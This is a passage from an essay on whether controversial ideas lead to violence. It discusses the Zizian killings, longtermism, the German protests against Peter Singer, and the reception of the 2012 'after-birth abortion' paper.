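Some journalists have also blamed fear of AI for the killings connected to the "Zizians", a small group around a blogger who had attended rationalist workshops and wrote about AI risk. The prosecutions in 2025 concerned the death of a border patrol agent in a shoot-out at a Vermont traffic stop and the killing of a California landlord who was due to testify against members of the group. The charges do not present either killing as an attempt to prevent an AI catastrophe. The group's beliefs may have helped isolate and harden its members, but that explanation comes from commentators.

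Even a clear case would be weak evidence that these ideas make violence more common. Suppose 10,000 people are convinced that humanity faces an existential catastrophe, and that they kill at about the world average rate of 6 homicides per 100,000 people a year. Over fifteen years they would commit about nine killings for the usual reasons. To show that the belief adds to the danger, a critic would have to compare believers with similar people who don't share it, and nobody seems to have done so. The lack of any atrocity so far is equally weak evidence against the danger, because Häggström's example concerns a president, and no strong longtermist is known to have governed a country.

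### Singer in Germany

Singer had himself been the target of an ideological reading. In June 1989 he was due to speak in Marburg at a symposium on bioengineering, ethics and mental disability. Disability groups protested because of his book *Practical Ethics*, which had appeared in German five years earlier, and the organisers withdrew his invitation and then cancelled the event. Protesters in Saarbrücken tried to drown him out with whistles and shouting. In Zurich in 1991, a protester pulled off his glasses and broke them.

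They had not misread the book. Singer argued that killing a disabled newborn is not morally equivalent to killing a person and is very often "not wrong at all". He considered a baby with haemophilia whose parents would have a healthier child if the baby died, and said that on one utilitarian view it would be right to kill the baby. He was arguing that killing identifiable individuals can be permissible, and that is still his claim when the passage is read with the rest of the chapter. Bostrom's remark about ripples includes no such claim.

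Germans also had a precedent in a 1920 tract by the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche, which called for the law to permit the destruction of "life unworthy of life". The Nazi state later murdered at least 200,000 disabled people, and doctors who took part cited the tract after the war.

Singer, three of whose grandparents died in the Holocaust, replied that the Nazis had killed for the sake of the race and the state, while he would leave the decision to parents and their doctors. Protesters who called him a Nazi ignored this important difference. They had a stronger case when they challenged his assumption that disability usually makes a life worse. Harriet McBryde Johnson, an American lawyer with a muscle-wasting disease, debated him at Princeton in 2002 and argued that nobody can predict from a disability how good a person's life will be.

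Dutch doctors have since adopted a protocol that allows them to end the life of a newborn who is suffering unbearably with no hope of improvement, if both parents agree. It would not cover haemophilia. The protocol grew out of medical practice and court cases, and it isn't evidence that Singer's book caused it or that he was wrong to expect such conditions to hold. The protesters feared that his argument would lead back to a state programme of killing, which has not happened.

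### The paper on newborns

In February 2012 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published *After-birth abortion: why should the baby live?* by Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva. They argued that newborns, like fetuses, lack the moral status of persons, and that killing a newborn should therefore be permissible whenever abortion is, even if the baby is healthy. The story spread through blogs and newspapers within days, and both philosophers received death threats.

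In an open letter about "After-birth abortion: why should the baby live?", Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva explained that they had written the paper for other bioethicists, who already knew the forty-year-old argument. They called it an exercise in logic and said they had never meant to suggest that killing newborns should become legal. The point about law is fair, since someone can think an act morally permissible and still want the law to forbid it. But the abstract asserts that the killing "should be permissible", which goes beyond exploring what follows from a premise. Critics therefore understood the moral claim correctly, but were wrong to treat it as a proposal to change the law.

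Opponents of abortion also used the paper in a way Giubilini and Minerva hadn't intended. They accepted that abortion and infanticide are either both permissible or both wrong, and concluded that both are wrong. Readers couldn't determine from the comparison alone whether to give up the view that abortion is permissible or the view that infanticide is wrong. Minerva later founded the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* with Singer and the philosopher Jeff McMahan. It lets authors publish under a pseudonym if they fear for their careers or safety.
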